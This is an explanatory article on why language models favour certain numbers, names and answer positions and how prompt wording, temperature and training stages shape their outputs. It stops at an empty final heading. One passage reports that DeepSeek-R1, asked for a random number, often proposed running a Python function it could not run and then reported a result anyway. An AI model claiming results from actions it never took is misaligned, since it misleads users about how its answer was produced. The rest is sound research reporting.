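# How Numbers, Starting Points and Prompt Wording Change What Language Models Answer

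## What counts as an arbitrary choice when a language model is asked a question?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user types some text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. The continuation depends on what the prompt asks, but also on things with no bearing on the question, such as which of two equivalent phrasings the user typed. When a prompt leaves the answer open, for example by asking for a number or a letter, models tend to give the same few answers. This matters most to researchers who run experiments on language models or use them in place of human participants, because every such experiment involves many small choices, any of which may change the result.

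A choice in the prompt is arbitrary if swapping it for the alternative gives the model no information relevant to the right answer. The model also makes an arbitrary choice in its answer when nothing in the prompt favours one option over another. These tests can be difficult to apply, and applying them requires some idea of what the model computes.

### How a model picks its next word

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a group of digits. Before writing each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After the prompt "So long and thanks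 for", the most probable next word is "all", with a probability of 0.44.

A decoding method then has to choose a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "the", at 0.33, about a third of the time. Either way, the chosen token is added to the prompt before the model computes probabilities for the next position, so an early choice remains part of the input for every later token.

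Temperature is the setting that controls how far a model departs from its most probable next token. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. Low temperatures stretch the gaps between scores and high ones shrink them, as the four-word example shows:

| Next word | Score | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
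| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

"Temperature zero" conventionally means greedy decoding, because sampling divides by the temperature and division by zero is undefined. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before sampling, because a real vocabulary has so many of them that the system would otherwise pick one often enough to produce odd sentences.

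A language model's answer depends on both the probabilities the model computes and the procedure used to select from them, so a tally of answers reflects their combined effect.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting it to give more probability to whichever token came next. The resulting base model only continues text, so a researcher who wants an answer from it has to write text that an answer would follow, such as a question followed by "A:".

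An instruction-tuned model, the kind most people have used, is a base model with further training. Developers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Then they give it pairs of responses and train it to produce the one marked as better, usually by people. Some writers use "instruction tuning" only for the first stage, but here it covers both, since publicly released models have normally been through both.

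A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI hides this text from users but bills them for it, and offers an effort setting that controls how much the model writes.

Measurement is harder when a model reasons before answering. With a model that answers directly, a researcher can ask for a number and read off the probability of each number at the next position. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons by default. The next token was a marker opening the reasoning, with probability 0.99965, and the probability of a bare number was around 6 in a quadrillion, so Ansari had to switch the reasoning off to get a measurement. With reasoning on, the probability of answering 7 is a sum over every line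 of working the model might have written first. No one can compute that sum, so researchers ask many times and count the answers.

Some models let users change fewer settings than others. In 2025 Microsoft listed temperature and token probabilities as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that Anthropic model ignores any temperature setting. The advice to "run it at temperature zero" does not apply to these models.

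### Four effects that are easy to confuse

The simplest effect is a preference among equally valid answers. Ansari asked models for a random integer from 1 to 30. The instruction-tuned version of gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, answered 17 with a probability of 0.9996, while the base version did so with a probability of 0.03, close to an even share of 1/30. Every integer in the range is a valid answer, so only the distribution can be wrong, and whether it is depends on the request. The preference for 17 is a problem if the user is drawing lots, but not if any number will do.

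Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) includes changes as slight as a spelling error. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" as two equivalent wordings. A model that gets one right and the other wrong is prompt-sensitive.

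A model can respond to a starting point only in a task with several steps. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, had groups of sixteen copies of a model search a grid for hidden payoffs over fifteen rounds. Each copy could see its own past choices and those of three neighbours. In the first round the copies had no earlier choices to learn from, and 7,677 of 7,680 first choices were the exact centre, (50, 50). The researchers then added one sentence to the first prompt, telling each copy to begin at a random point, and kept the instructions for later rounds the same. The average payoff over the whole game rose by 9.44 points on a scale of 100, presumably because sixteen copies that choose the same point learn only one payoff between them. The pull towards the centre looks like the kind of preference seen in gemma-3-4b,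 but the response to the starting point is a separate effect because the opening move changed the fourteen rounds after it.

Run-to-run variation is the difference between answers to the same prompt. Sampling causes it at any temperature above zero. At a temperature of 0.7, Faghih and colleagues asked the model Qwen-3 8B questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When they asked a question twice in identical words, one answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of cases.

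Answers to two wordings of a question can disagree because of the wording or because each answer is drawn at random. To separate these effects, Faghih and colleagues wrote seven equivalent wordings of each question and drew five answers to each wording. For Qwen-3 8B, answers to different wordings disagreed in 17.2% of cases, while repeated answers to the same wording disagreed in 6.6%. The wording therefore accounts for about 10.6 percentage points, but a study that compared one answer per wording would have attributed all 17.2 points to it. Across four models and three sets of questions, rewording produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was a model that got about 1% of the questions right, which left very little room for disagreement.

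Greedy decoding reduces run-to-run variation but doesn't eliminate it. The same prompt should in theory always yield the same text, but Faghih and colleagues found that repeated greedy runs differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases because of small irregularities in the computation. Runs with different wordings differed in up to 16.4% of cases.

How much the distinction matters depends on what a researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides up the variance in the ideas that models produced on request:

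| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated sampling of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

If someone tries two prompts once each on one model and compares how original the ideas are, they have a fair chance of seeing a real effect of the prompt. If they compare the number of ideas instead, any difference is mostly noise, because repeating the same prompt contributes eight times as much variance in that number as changing the prompt does.

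### Putting a number on a preference

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far a model's answers are from an even spread. If there are N equally good answers, each has a fair share of 1/N. Write p(n) for the probability that the model gives to answer n. Then

TV = ½ Σ|p(n) − 1/N|

where the sum runs over all N answers. Suppose a model, asked for a number from 1 to 10, gives 7 with probability 0.7 and shares the remaining 0.3 equally among the other nine, which get 0.033 each. The 7 is 0.6 above its fair share of 0.1. Each of the others is 0.067 below, and nine of those shortfalls also come to 0.6. The total is 1.2, and half of that is 0.6.

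The sum is halved because misplaced probability counts twice, once as an excess and once as a shortfall. The result is the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even, here 60%. An even spread scores 0, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 for ten numbers and 0.99 for a hundred. A comparison between ranges should therefore divide each score by the maximum for its range. TV does not show which answer the model favours, so a model that favoured 3 to the same degree would also score 0.6.

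The case above isn't extreme. Ansari measured open models with at most 8 billion parameters at a temperature of 1. For numbers from 1 to 10, the median TV was 0.190 for base models and 0.736 for instruction-tuned ones.

Temperature strongly affects these figures. If each number in the worked case is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of 7 from 0.7 to 0.98 and TV from 0.6 to 0.88, though the model itself hasn't changed. At temperature zero the model answers 7 every time, which looks perfectly consistent but is as far from random as possible. At a temperature of 1, two runs of the same prompt would disagree half the time, compared with 90% of the time for a model that chose every number equally often. Any variation between runs is a fault when the question is the capital of France, but when the prompt asks for a random number, more variation is better,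 up to that 90% rate.

Counting answers also exaggerates TV, because small samples are uneven by chance. For example, 100 draws from a perfectly even source of ten numbers will give a TV of about 0.12 by luck alone, and samples of about 100 are typical in this field. Ansari avoided the problem by computing the probabilities directly. For each integer, Ansari took its spelling with and without a leading space, multiplied the probability of each by the probability that the model stops there, and added the two products. Without the stopping step, the figure for 1 would include cases in which the model goes on to write 17. Dividing this sum by the total for all valid integers gives p(n). The method works only where a researcher can see the model's probabilities, which rules out most of the commercial models that people use.

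### When a change of wording should change the answer

A model should sometimes change its reply when the wording of a question changes. For example, someone who asks "Remind me, isn't the capital of France Lyon?" instead of "What is the capital of France?" is mistaken and might welcome a gentle correction. The tone of a good reply should reflect that, but the answer should still be Paris. Whether the rewording is arbitrary therefore depends on which part of the reply a study scores.

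Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, argue that research on prompts has focused too much on how far answers move and too little on the direction. They gave three models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it, or leaves the matter open. Some prompts were neutral and others drew attention to one of the three relations. Besides counting how often the answer changed, they checked whether it moved towards the relation the prompt stressed. Such a change is a response to the prompt's meaning, so it makes little sense to group it with the effects of a stray comma. It can still be a mistake, because a prompt that stresses contradiction is a reason to look harder for one but doesn't make two compatible sentences contradict each other.

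The opposite error is to call two prompts equivalent when they aren't. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes and asked each for the twenty most promising, using two prompts that the paper introduces as semantically equivalent. Each model's answers barely varied when Riasat repeated a prompt. Between the two prompts, GPT-5.2's lists shared 17 of the 20 genes, Gemini's shared 3 and Claude's shared all 20. If the prompts were equivalent, these results would show that Gemini was far less robust to rewording than Claude.

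The two prompts, printed in the appendix, gave different instructions. One was to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with its statistical significance, and the other was to rank mainly by size and use significance only to break ties. Riasat allows that this shift in emphasis may explain part of the result. For Gemini, it could explain nearly all of it. On an earlier prompt almost identical to the first, Gemini's list had exactly matched a ranking by significance, so an instruction to rank mainly by size was a good reason to change most of the list. Claude's perfect score is more worrying. On that same earlier prompt, none of its genes had matched the reference ranking, and a list that stays the same when the instructions change may only mean that the model ignored them.

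Researchers therefore need to check that rewordings are equivalent before measuring sensitivity. Faghih and colleagues had language models vet every rewording, then had people examine 1,072 pairs. The people agreed with the vetting on 97% to 98% of them. The few faulty rewordings that passed the vetting could explain some of the gap between 6.6% and 17.2%, but far from all of it.

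## Which numbers do language models favour, and why?

Asking a language model for a random number is the simplest way to see which numbers it prefers, because every number in the range is a valid answer. In 2024 Gramener, a data-science company, asked three chatbots for a random number from 0 to 100 and published the results as *LLMs have favorites numbers*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo most often gave 47, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave 42, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave 72. All three often gave numbers ending in 7 and rarely gave single digits or multiples of five. Six months earlier another company, LenioLabs, had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's favourite was 42, so a model's favourite can change while the product's name stays the same.

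Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, ran a much larger test, with 100 calls for each combination of six models, seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures, or 75,600 calls in total. The most popular answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1–5, 5 and 7 for 1–10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1–100. Answers also varied with the language of the prompt. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 to every English request for a number from 1 to 10, but to only 34% of the Japanese ones. Llama 3.1 preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian.

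One of the six, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model. For the range 1–100, its written reasoning sometimes went through about 40 candidates before it answered. In more than 60% of calls it proposed running a random-number function in Python, which it could not do, and in many of those calls it reported a result anyway. Its answers still clustered about as heavily as those of the other models.

### Computing the probability of every number

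A tally of 100 answers gives only a rough picture of a model's preferences, because it can't separate the numbers the model avoids from those missing by chance. Even if every number from 1 to 100 were equally likely, about 37 of them would never come up in 100 draws.

Ansari avoided this by computing each number's probability directly, including the chance that the model stops there. This also leaves out the decoder, so the result describes the model alone. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time. It gives "1" a probability of 0.5, then "7" a probability of 0.4, then stops with probability 0.9. The answer 17 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the model would stop right after "1" only 1% of the time, the answer 1 has probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, whereas leaving out the stopping step would give 0.5.

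The probabilities of all valid numbers add up to the share of the time the model gives a bare number. The base version of Mistral-7B had a total variation distance (TV) of 0.061 for the range 1–30, which would have made it the most even model in the study. But it gave a bare number only 2.7% of the time, so its TV describes a small and possibly unusual part of its output. Ansari left out every model that gave a bare number less than 10% of the time. To check the method, Ansari drew 5,000 real answers from the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The computed probability of its favourite number, 15, was 0.579, and the observed share was 0.587.

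The study covered 18 model lines and ranges ending at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100. For 15 of the lines, both the base and the instruction-tuned version gave usable answers. Ansari asked the tuned models for a random integer in the range and no other text, and began their reply with "Answer: " so that the number had to come next. The base models were given two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, followed by a third request and "A:". The answer therefore comes at the same point for both, but the prompts differ in format, which could explain some of the difference between the two versions.

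### What changes with instruction tuning

In all 15 pairs, the tuned model spread its answers less evenly than its base model. For the range 1–30, where TV distance from uniform can't exceed 0.967, the smallest rise was in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was in gemma-3-4b, from 0.135 to 0.966, which means it almost always answered 17. OLMo-2-7B, the most even of the usable base models, went from 0.063 to 0.520. The agreement across all the pairs is striking, although they come from only five developers and so aren't 15 independent confirmations.

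The next table shows which number was most often a model's favourite. Ansari measured nearly every tuned model twice, with and without the supplied "Answer: ", so there are 33 tuned results.

| Range | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 (13 of 16) | 3 (30 of 33) |
| 1–10 | 7 (11 of 16) | 7 (28 of 33) |
| 1–20 | 15 (5 of 16) | 14 (12 of 33) |
| 1–30 | 17 (6 of 16) | 17 (14 of 33) |
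| 1–100 | 50 (4 of 16) | 42 (13 of 33) |

Models agree on 3 and 7 in the short ranges, and much less above 10. In the range 1–100, each of the three numbers that Coronado-Blázquez reported is the favourite in some tuned results, but only a few of the 33: 73 leads in 6, 47 in 2 and 37 in 1. The number 17 isn't a general favourite either, although people often call it a chatbot's typical "random" choice. For the range 1–30, its probability rose with tuning in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 0.178 to 0.0004, because the tuned model nearly always answers 15. Tuning concentrated the probability every time, but on different numbers in different models.

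The numbers that lose out are more consistent than the ones that win. In this table 1.00 means no preference, and each figure is the median across models:

| Numbers | Base, 1–30 | Tuned, 1–30 | Base, 1–100 | Tuned, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first number, 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| The last number | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
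| Odd numbers against even ones | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 2.09 |

Base models give the two endpoints only about a third as often as the numbers between them, and tuned models almost never give them. Base models give round numbers about as often as other numbers, and only tuned models avoid them. The evidence on round numbers is much stronger in the longer range, because the range 1–30 has only two multiples of 10 (10 and 20) once the endpoint 30 is excluded.

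The preference for odd numbers is the least secure of these results. In the range 1–5, a simple comparison gives odd numbers 7.32 times the weight of even ones, but only because the usual answer is 3. Ansari therefore removed the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's favourite before comparing. After that, 27 of the 33 tuned results favoured odd numbers in the range 1–100, but only 21 did in the range 1–30, which could easily be chance. Removing each model's top three numbers rather than one lowers the figure from 2.09 to 1.20, so a few popular numbers that happen to be odd account for much of the effect.

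The decoder does little to create these preferences. A common setting, top-p 0.95, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. At a temperature of 1, this setting added a median of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.082 to TV in the range 1–30. Lowering the temperature has a much larger effect, but it only exaggerates preferences already present in the model's probabilities.

### How far the models resemble people

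People also favour certain numbers. In a 1976 study that Ansari uses for comparison, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across that study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka argued that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous. They conjectured that 7 does so because it is the only digit that is not an endpoint (0 or 1), the midpoint (5), even, or a multiple of 3.

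The tuned models fit part of this account. They share the favourite, 7, and avoid endpoints even more strongly than the account suggests. They lean towards odd numbers, though this is clear only in the range 1–100. They don't avoid midpoints, since their favourite in the range 1–5 is 3. We can't tell from Ansari's data whether they avoid multiples of 3. After the exclusions, the only odd numbers up to 30 that aren't prime are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3, so avoiding multiples of 3 would look the same as preferring primes.

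People probably avoid round numbers too, as tuned models do. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal online survey of 200,000 people in which the least popular choices from 1 to 100 were multiples of 10. The respondents were a video channel's audience rather than a careful sample, but people who want a number to look random have an obvious reason to avoid 50. Kubovy and Psotka's account doesn't cover this avoidance, and Ansari treats it as a feature of tuned models with no counterpart in the human studies the paper cites.

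The match is worse for particular numbers above 10. Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group of people for a random number from 1 to 100 and another group for their favourite number. The most common random numbers were 5, 67 and 69, which tied for first place. The number 42 stood out only among the favourites. It is famous as the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When a model gives 42 as a random number, it gives an answer that people are more likely to give when asked for their favourite number.

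The models' answers are also far more concentrated than people's. About 28% of people chose 7, whereas GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose it about 80% of the time in Coronado-Blázquez's test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a survey asks many people once each and these experiments ask one model many times, and a person asked repeatedly might also say 7 every time. But the difference still matters to a researcher who replaces a thousand survey participants with a thousand calls to one model, because the model's answers vary much less than people's.

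### Numbers in the training text

Coronado-Blázquez argues that how often models have seen a number does not by itself explain which numbers they favour. In many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with the digit 1, a pattern known as Benford's law. If models simply repeated the numbers they had seen most often, they should choose 1 far more than any other number, especially in the range 1–5. They almost never chose it, except when two of them received the request in Japanese.

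This argument doesn't rule out the training text as the cause, though. A model predicts what follows a particular prompt, so the relevant frequency is how often each number follows a request to pick one. There, 7 and 42 may well be common and 1 rare. Results from base models support this explanation, because these models are trained only on text, and most of them already favour 7 in the range 1–10 and choose the endpoints less often than a uniform random choice would. The differences between languages also fit, since people who write in Japanese may have different habits from people who write in English.

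But the training text can't be the whole explanation, because base models have only mild preferences. OLMo-2-7B gives its favourite number from 1 to 30 a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.033 if all the numbers were equally likely. Base models also don't avoid round numbers. Something in later training must add that avoidance and turn a mild preference into a near certainty.

### What preference training adds

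Ansari compared only the first and last stages of training. The best evidence on numbers from the stages between comes from *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025). West and Potts compared the base model Llama 3.1, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned models built from it. They asked each for an integer from 0 to 10, chosen uniformly, until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model's most common answer was already 7, by a small margin. By West and Potts's measure, the tuned models were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model. The tuned model trained only on example responses was the least distorted, and Meta's own release, which had also been through preference training, was the most distorted. The larger models were further from an even spread than the smaller ones in every case.

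West and Potts also showed that an opponent can exploit predictable choices. They had the models play rock, paper, scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and always played the move most likely to win. A player who gave each move the same probability would break even on average. Over 100 rounds, losses exceeded wins by 15 for the 70-billion-parameter base model, 21 for the model trained only on examples, and 50 for Meta's release.

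Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They had people judge short poems by the base model and two tuned models. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, but people's preferences had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34). If raters like what is pleasant and familiar, training a model on their choices will make it more predictable.

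Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, turned this idea into a formula. Preference training rewards a model for answers that raters like, and penalises it for drifting from the model it started as. Write β for the strength of the penalty and α for the extra reward that raters give to typical text. Then the best achievable probability of an answer y is proportional to

p_start(y)^γ × exp(quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

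Here p_start(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to y. When every answer is equally good, as with random numbers, the second factor is the same for all of them and drops out. This leaves the starting distribution raised to the power γ, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose the starting model gives 7 a probability of 0.2 and shares the rest equally among the other nine numbers. With γ at 5, the probability of 7 rises to 0.86, so even a small preference for typical answers can produce a strong favourite.

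To test whether raters prefer typical responses, *Verbalized Sampling* took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of ratings, with both responses in each pair rated equally correct. Raters found the more typical response more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical responses, but perhaps not that they are biased, because one of two equally correct responses can be clearer, and clear writing may also be more typical.

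The formula fits Ansari's results less well. If training only sharpens the starting distribution, the favourite should stay the same and grow stronger. This is roughly what happens in the range 1–10, where 7 is the favourite both before and after training. In the range 1–30, however, only 3 of the 15 pairs kept the base model's favourite. Sharpening also cannot explain why multiples of 10 go from about their proportional share of answers to almost none.

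The theory could still be right for either of two reasons. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned from example responses, and this earlier stage may change which number the model favours before preference training makes it favour that number more strongly. Raters may also prefer some numbers to others. Someone who asks for a random number may find 20 a slightly worse answer than 17.

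Such a slight difference could be enough. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of variety to the penalty for drifting, which in its current form leads models to overweight majority opinions. The formula above shows how this can happen even with α at zero. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer 17 to 20 and that the starting model gives both the same probability. With β at 0.1, a common value, the trained model would choose 17 over 20 about 98% of the time. On this account, a mild and widely shared feeling that round numbers don't look random would be enough, even if raters had no preference for typical text. No one has shown that this happened to the models Ansari measured, but it would explain why they avoid round numbers, which sharpening alone does not.

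Preference training may not be the main culprit in every model, however. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. They measured how much the meaning of 16 answers to the same prompt varied, averaged over 15 tasks such as summarising, mathematics and story writing:

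| Stage | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example responses | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left, compared with the base model | 38% | 34% |

Think, the reasoning version, lost 62% of the base model's variety when it was trained on examples, and the later stages changed little. Two other language models wrote those examples, whereas Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. Switching off Think's reasoning didn't bring the variety back. The content of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this, finding that training on examples can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. The influence of the data would also explain why West and Potts found this stage the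 least harmful, while in Olmo 3 it was the most harmful.

Some of the variety that Karouzos and colleagues saw disappear consisted of mistakes, and losing them does no harm. But any number in the range is a valid answer to a request for a random number, so a loss of variety there can't be justified as removing mistakes.

### How a number is split into tokens

Qwen models write 17 as two tokens, "1" and then "7", while Llama 3 models write it as one. A model that writes digit by digit has to choose the first digit before the second, so anything that makes "1" more likely as a first digit also makes every number from 10 to 19 more likely.

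Tokenisation can affect the odds, but it explains the favourites poorly. The number 7 is a single digit for every model and is still the favourite. In Ansari's data, 17 is the favourite from 1 to 30 both for the tuned Qwen3-4B, which writes it in two tokens, and for the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which writes it in one. Ansari didn't test tokenisation separately, and couldn't have done so with these models, because they also differ in size and training data.

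### One neuron in Qwen3-4B

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, instead looked inside a model, mainly Qwen3-4B, while it was choosing. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then thousands of neurons process each position separately. A neuron's activation is a number that controls how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the model's running computation.

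To find neurons that affect the choice of number, Huang and Liu took twelve wordings of a request for a number from 1 to 30 and changed only the upper limit, to 20, 35, 40 or 50. They recorded how much each neuron's activation changed just before the answer. They then gave each neuron two scores, one estimating its direct effect on the first digit and the other its effect on the relative odds of 17 and the number the model chose for the changed range. Considering only the last quarter of the layers, they pooled the top twenty neurons by each score and kept the best twenty overall.

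Next they set each of these neurons to zero in turn and discarded any whose removal changed the model's favourite in the ranges 1–10, 1–30 or 1–100. They picked neuron 8172 in layer 29 from the rest because removing it most increased the probability of 17 in the range 1–40. Earlier exploration had already pointed to this neuron, so the search was not entirely blind.

The test used new wordings of the request for a number from 1 to 40, with 32 sampled replies to each of the 16 wordings that qualified. Qwen3-4B answered 17 in 2% of replies normally and in 77% with the neuron set to zero. Removing any one of 100 randomly chosen neurons of similar weight raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003. Huang and Liu found neurons with similar effects in two related Qwen models, where the share of replies that were 17 rose from 0% to 69% in one and from 15% to 95% in the other.

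Removing this neuron makes the model answer 17 more often in the range 1–40, so its normal activity suppresses 17 there, and calling it a "17 neuron" would be misleading. Its effect isn't specific to that range, since removing it also changed the model's answer for 1–20 from 13 to 5. This was one of several checks that the neuron failed.

The second experiment followed a much smaller change through the model. The prompt was "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.596 and 15 a probability of 0.404. Just before the answer, Huang and Liu moved the neuron's activation from −9.86 to −8.04, then removed the edit. The model still wrote "1" first, but its second digit changed from 7 to 5, even though the edit was over and the preceding text was the same.

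The edit could still matter because a model stores intermediate results for every position and uses them to write later tokens. Changing the neuron in layer 29 altered the results that layers 30 to 35 stored at the position before the answer. Huang and Liu copied those stored results from the edited run into an unedited one, and the answer again became 15. The results from layers 32 and 33 alone accounted for about 68% of the shift in the odds between 7 and 5, which wasn't enough to change 17 to 15. However, copying the unedited results for those two layers into the edited run did change 15 back to 17.

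Huang and Liu then traced part of this influence to one of the 32 attention heads in layer 33, the units that read the stored results. Undoing the edit's effect on this head reversed about 36% of the original shift, more than four times as much as undoing it on the other 31 heads together. Yet these two reversals made almost equal direct contributions to the odds. The difference arose in the neurons of the last two layers and almost vanished when the researchers held those neurons' output fixed. So even in this simple case, no single part of the model determines the second digit.

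The switch depended on unusually close starting odds between 17 and 15, about 1.5 to 1. Across the eighteen prompts in that set, the median was nearly 400 million to 1 in favour of one or the other. Huang and Liu measured 199 combinations of prompt and edit, and this was the only one in which the favourite changed. On another prompt, a slightly stronger edit in the same direction reduced the odds of 7 over 5 from about 56,000 to 1 to about 39,000 to 1, and the answer stayed 17.

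Huang and Liu also tried twelve new wordings of the request for a number from 1 to 30, without any edit. Qwen3-4B answered 15 five times, and 5, 17, 23 and 25 once each. The other three times, it reached the length limit before choosing a number. With Ansari's single wording, the same model gave 17 a probability of 0.98. A favourite number therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and the favourites in Ansari's tables might change with another wording. The increase in concentration across all 15 pairs is much less likely to be due to the choice of wording, though Ansari didn't test that at scale.

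Huang and Liu acknowledge that these results don't explain why Qwen3-4B favours 17. Being able to change an answer through a neuron doesn't show that the neuron normally determines it. They tested this by giving the neuron the activation it has when the model is told to make every number equally likely. By their measure, the model's probabilities moved less than 1% of the way towards those that the instruction produces. In a similar test with requests for a "random" number, replacing the model's entire state at that layer closed 42% of the gap, while replacing the one neuron closed none of it. Most of what makes the model respond to an instruction must therefore lie outside this neuron.

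Their experiments also start from a finished model, so they can't show which part of its training created the preference. Olmo 3 would be a good model for studying this, because anyone can search its training data for requests to pick a number and apply Ansari's method to the version of the model from each training stage.

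## Which letters, names and words do models favour?

Models also have favourites when choosing between only two options. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) showed models two numbers, two baby names or two invented cities and asked which they preferred.

The numbers were 200 random integers from 0 to 999, and the names were the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names in the 2020 US census. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the 199 cities, which include Rome and Athens even though the request was for fictional ones. Blumer and colleagues arranged the items of each kind in a random circle and paired neighbours, so each item was compared with two others. They showed every pair in both orders, under each of 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?", for a total of 200 × 2 × 50 = 20,000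 comparisons for each model and each kind of item.

They then counted how often an option with some feature beat an option with less of it or none. A result of 50% means no preference. The ranges below cover five fairly small models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B.

| Feature | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Larger number | 70–79% |
| Prime number | 60–73% |
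| Name that starts with a vowel | 60–76% |
| Name more popular for babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
| Name more popular for babies born in 1960 | 34–42% |
| Name with a rounder sound | 53–62% |

The paper's title refers to the last row. People tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. Blumer and colleagues scored each name by its share of soft, bouba-like letters. This preference is the weakest in the table and, like the preference for primes, was statistically significant in only three of the five models.

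The models favour names that are in fashion, but they favoured the name that was more common in the whole population only 45% to 52% of the time.

Many of these features occur together. Emma and Olivia, for example, start with vowels and have been popular lately, so a preference for one feature could be mistaken for a preference for the other. Blumer and colleagues therefore built extra pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the rest. In these pairs, recent popularity still raised a name's chance of being chosen by 25 to 36 percentage points.

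The results for round numbers were less clear. In the ordinary pairs, each model chose the multiple of 10 between 37% and 52% of the time, which suggests mild avoidance or no preference. In the matched pairs, the range was 81% to 85%. Every multiple of 10 is also even and a multiple of 5, so no pair can completely isolate the effect of roundness. Tuned models clearly avoid round numbers when asked for a random number, but these results are too mixed to show that they avoid round numbers in general.

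### The order of the two options

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that chose the same name both times would pick the first name half the time. To reach 82%, Claude must have changed its choice when the order changed for at least 64% of pairs. Each name in those pairs was chosen once, which pulls all the other measured preferences towards 50%. This is probably part of why Claude's name preferences look weaker than the other models'.

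The same model chose the first number 63% of the time and the first city 51% of the time. The other four models chose the first name 51% to 57% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini chose the first city only 39% of the time. A model's position bias therefore varies with the type of item, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Lowering the temperature didn't remove the bias either, as Claude still chose the first name 82% of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

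### How paraphrases switch preferences on and off

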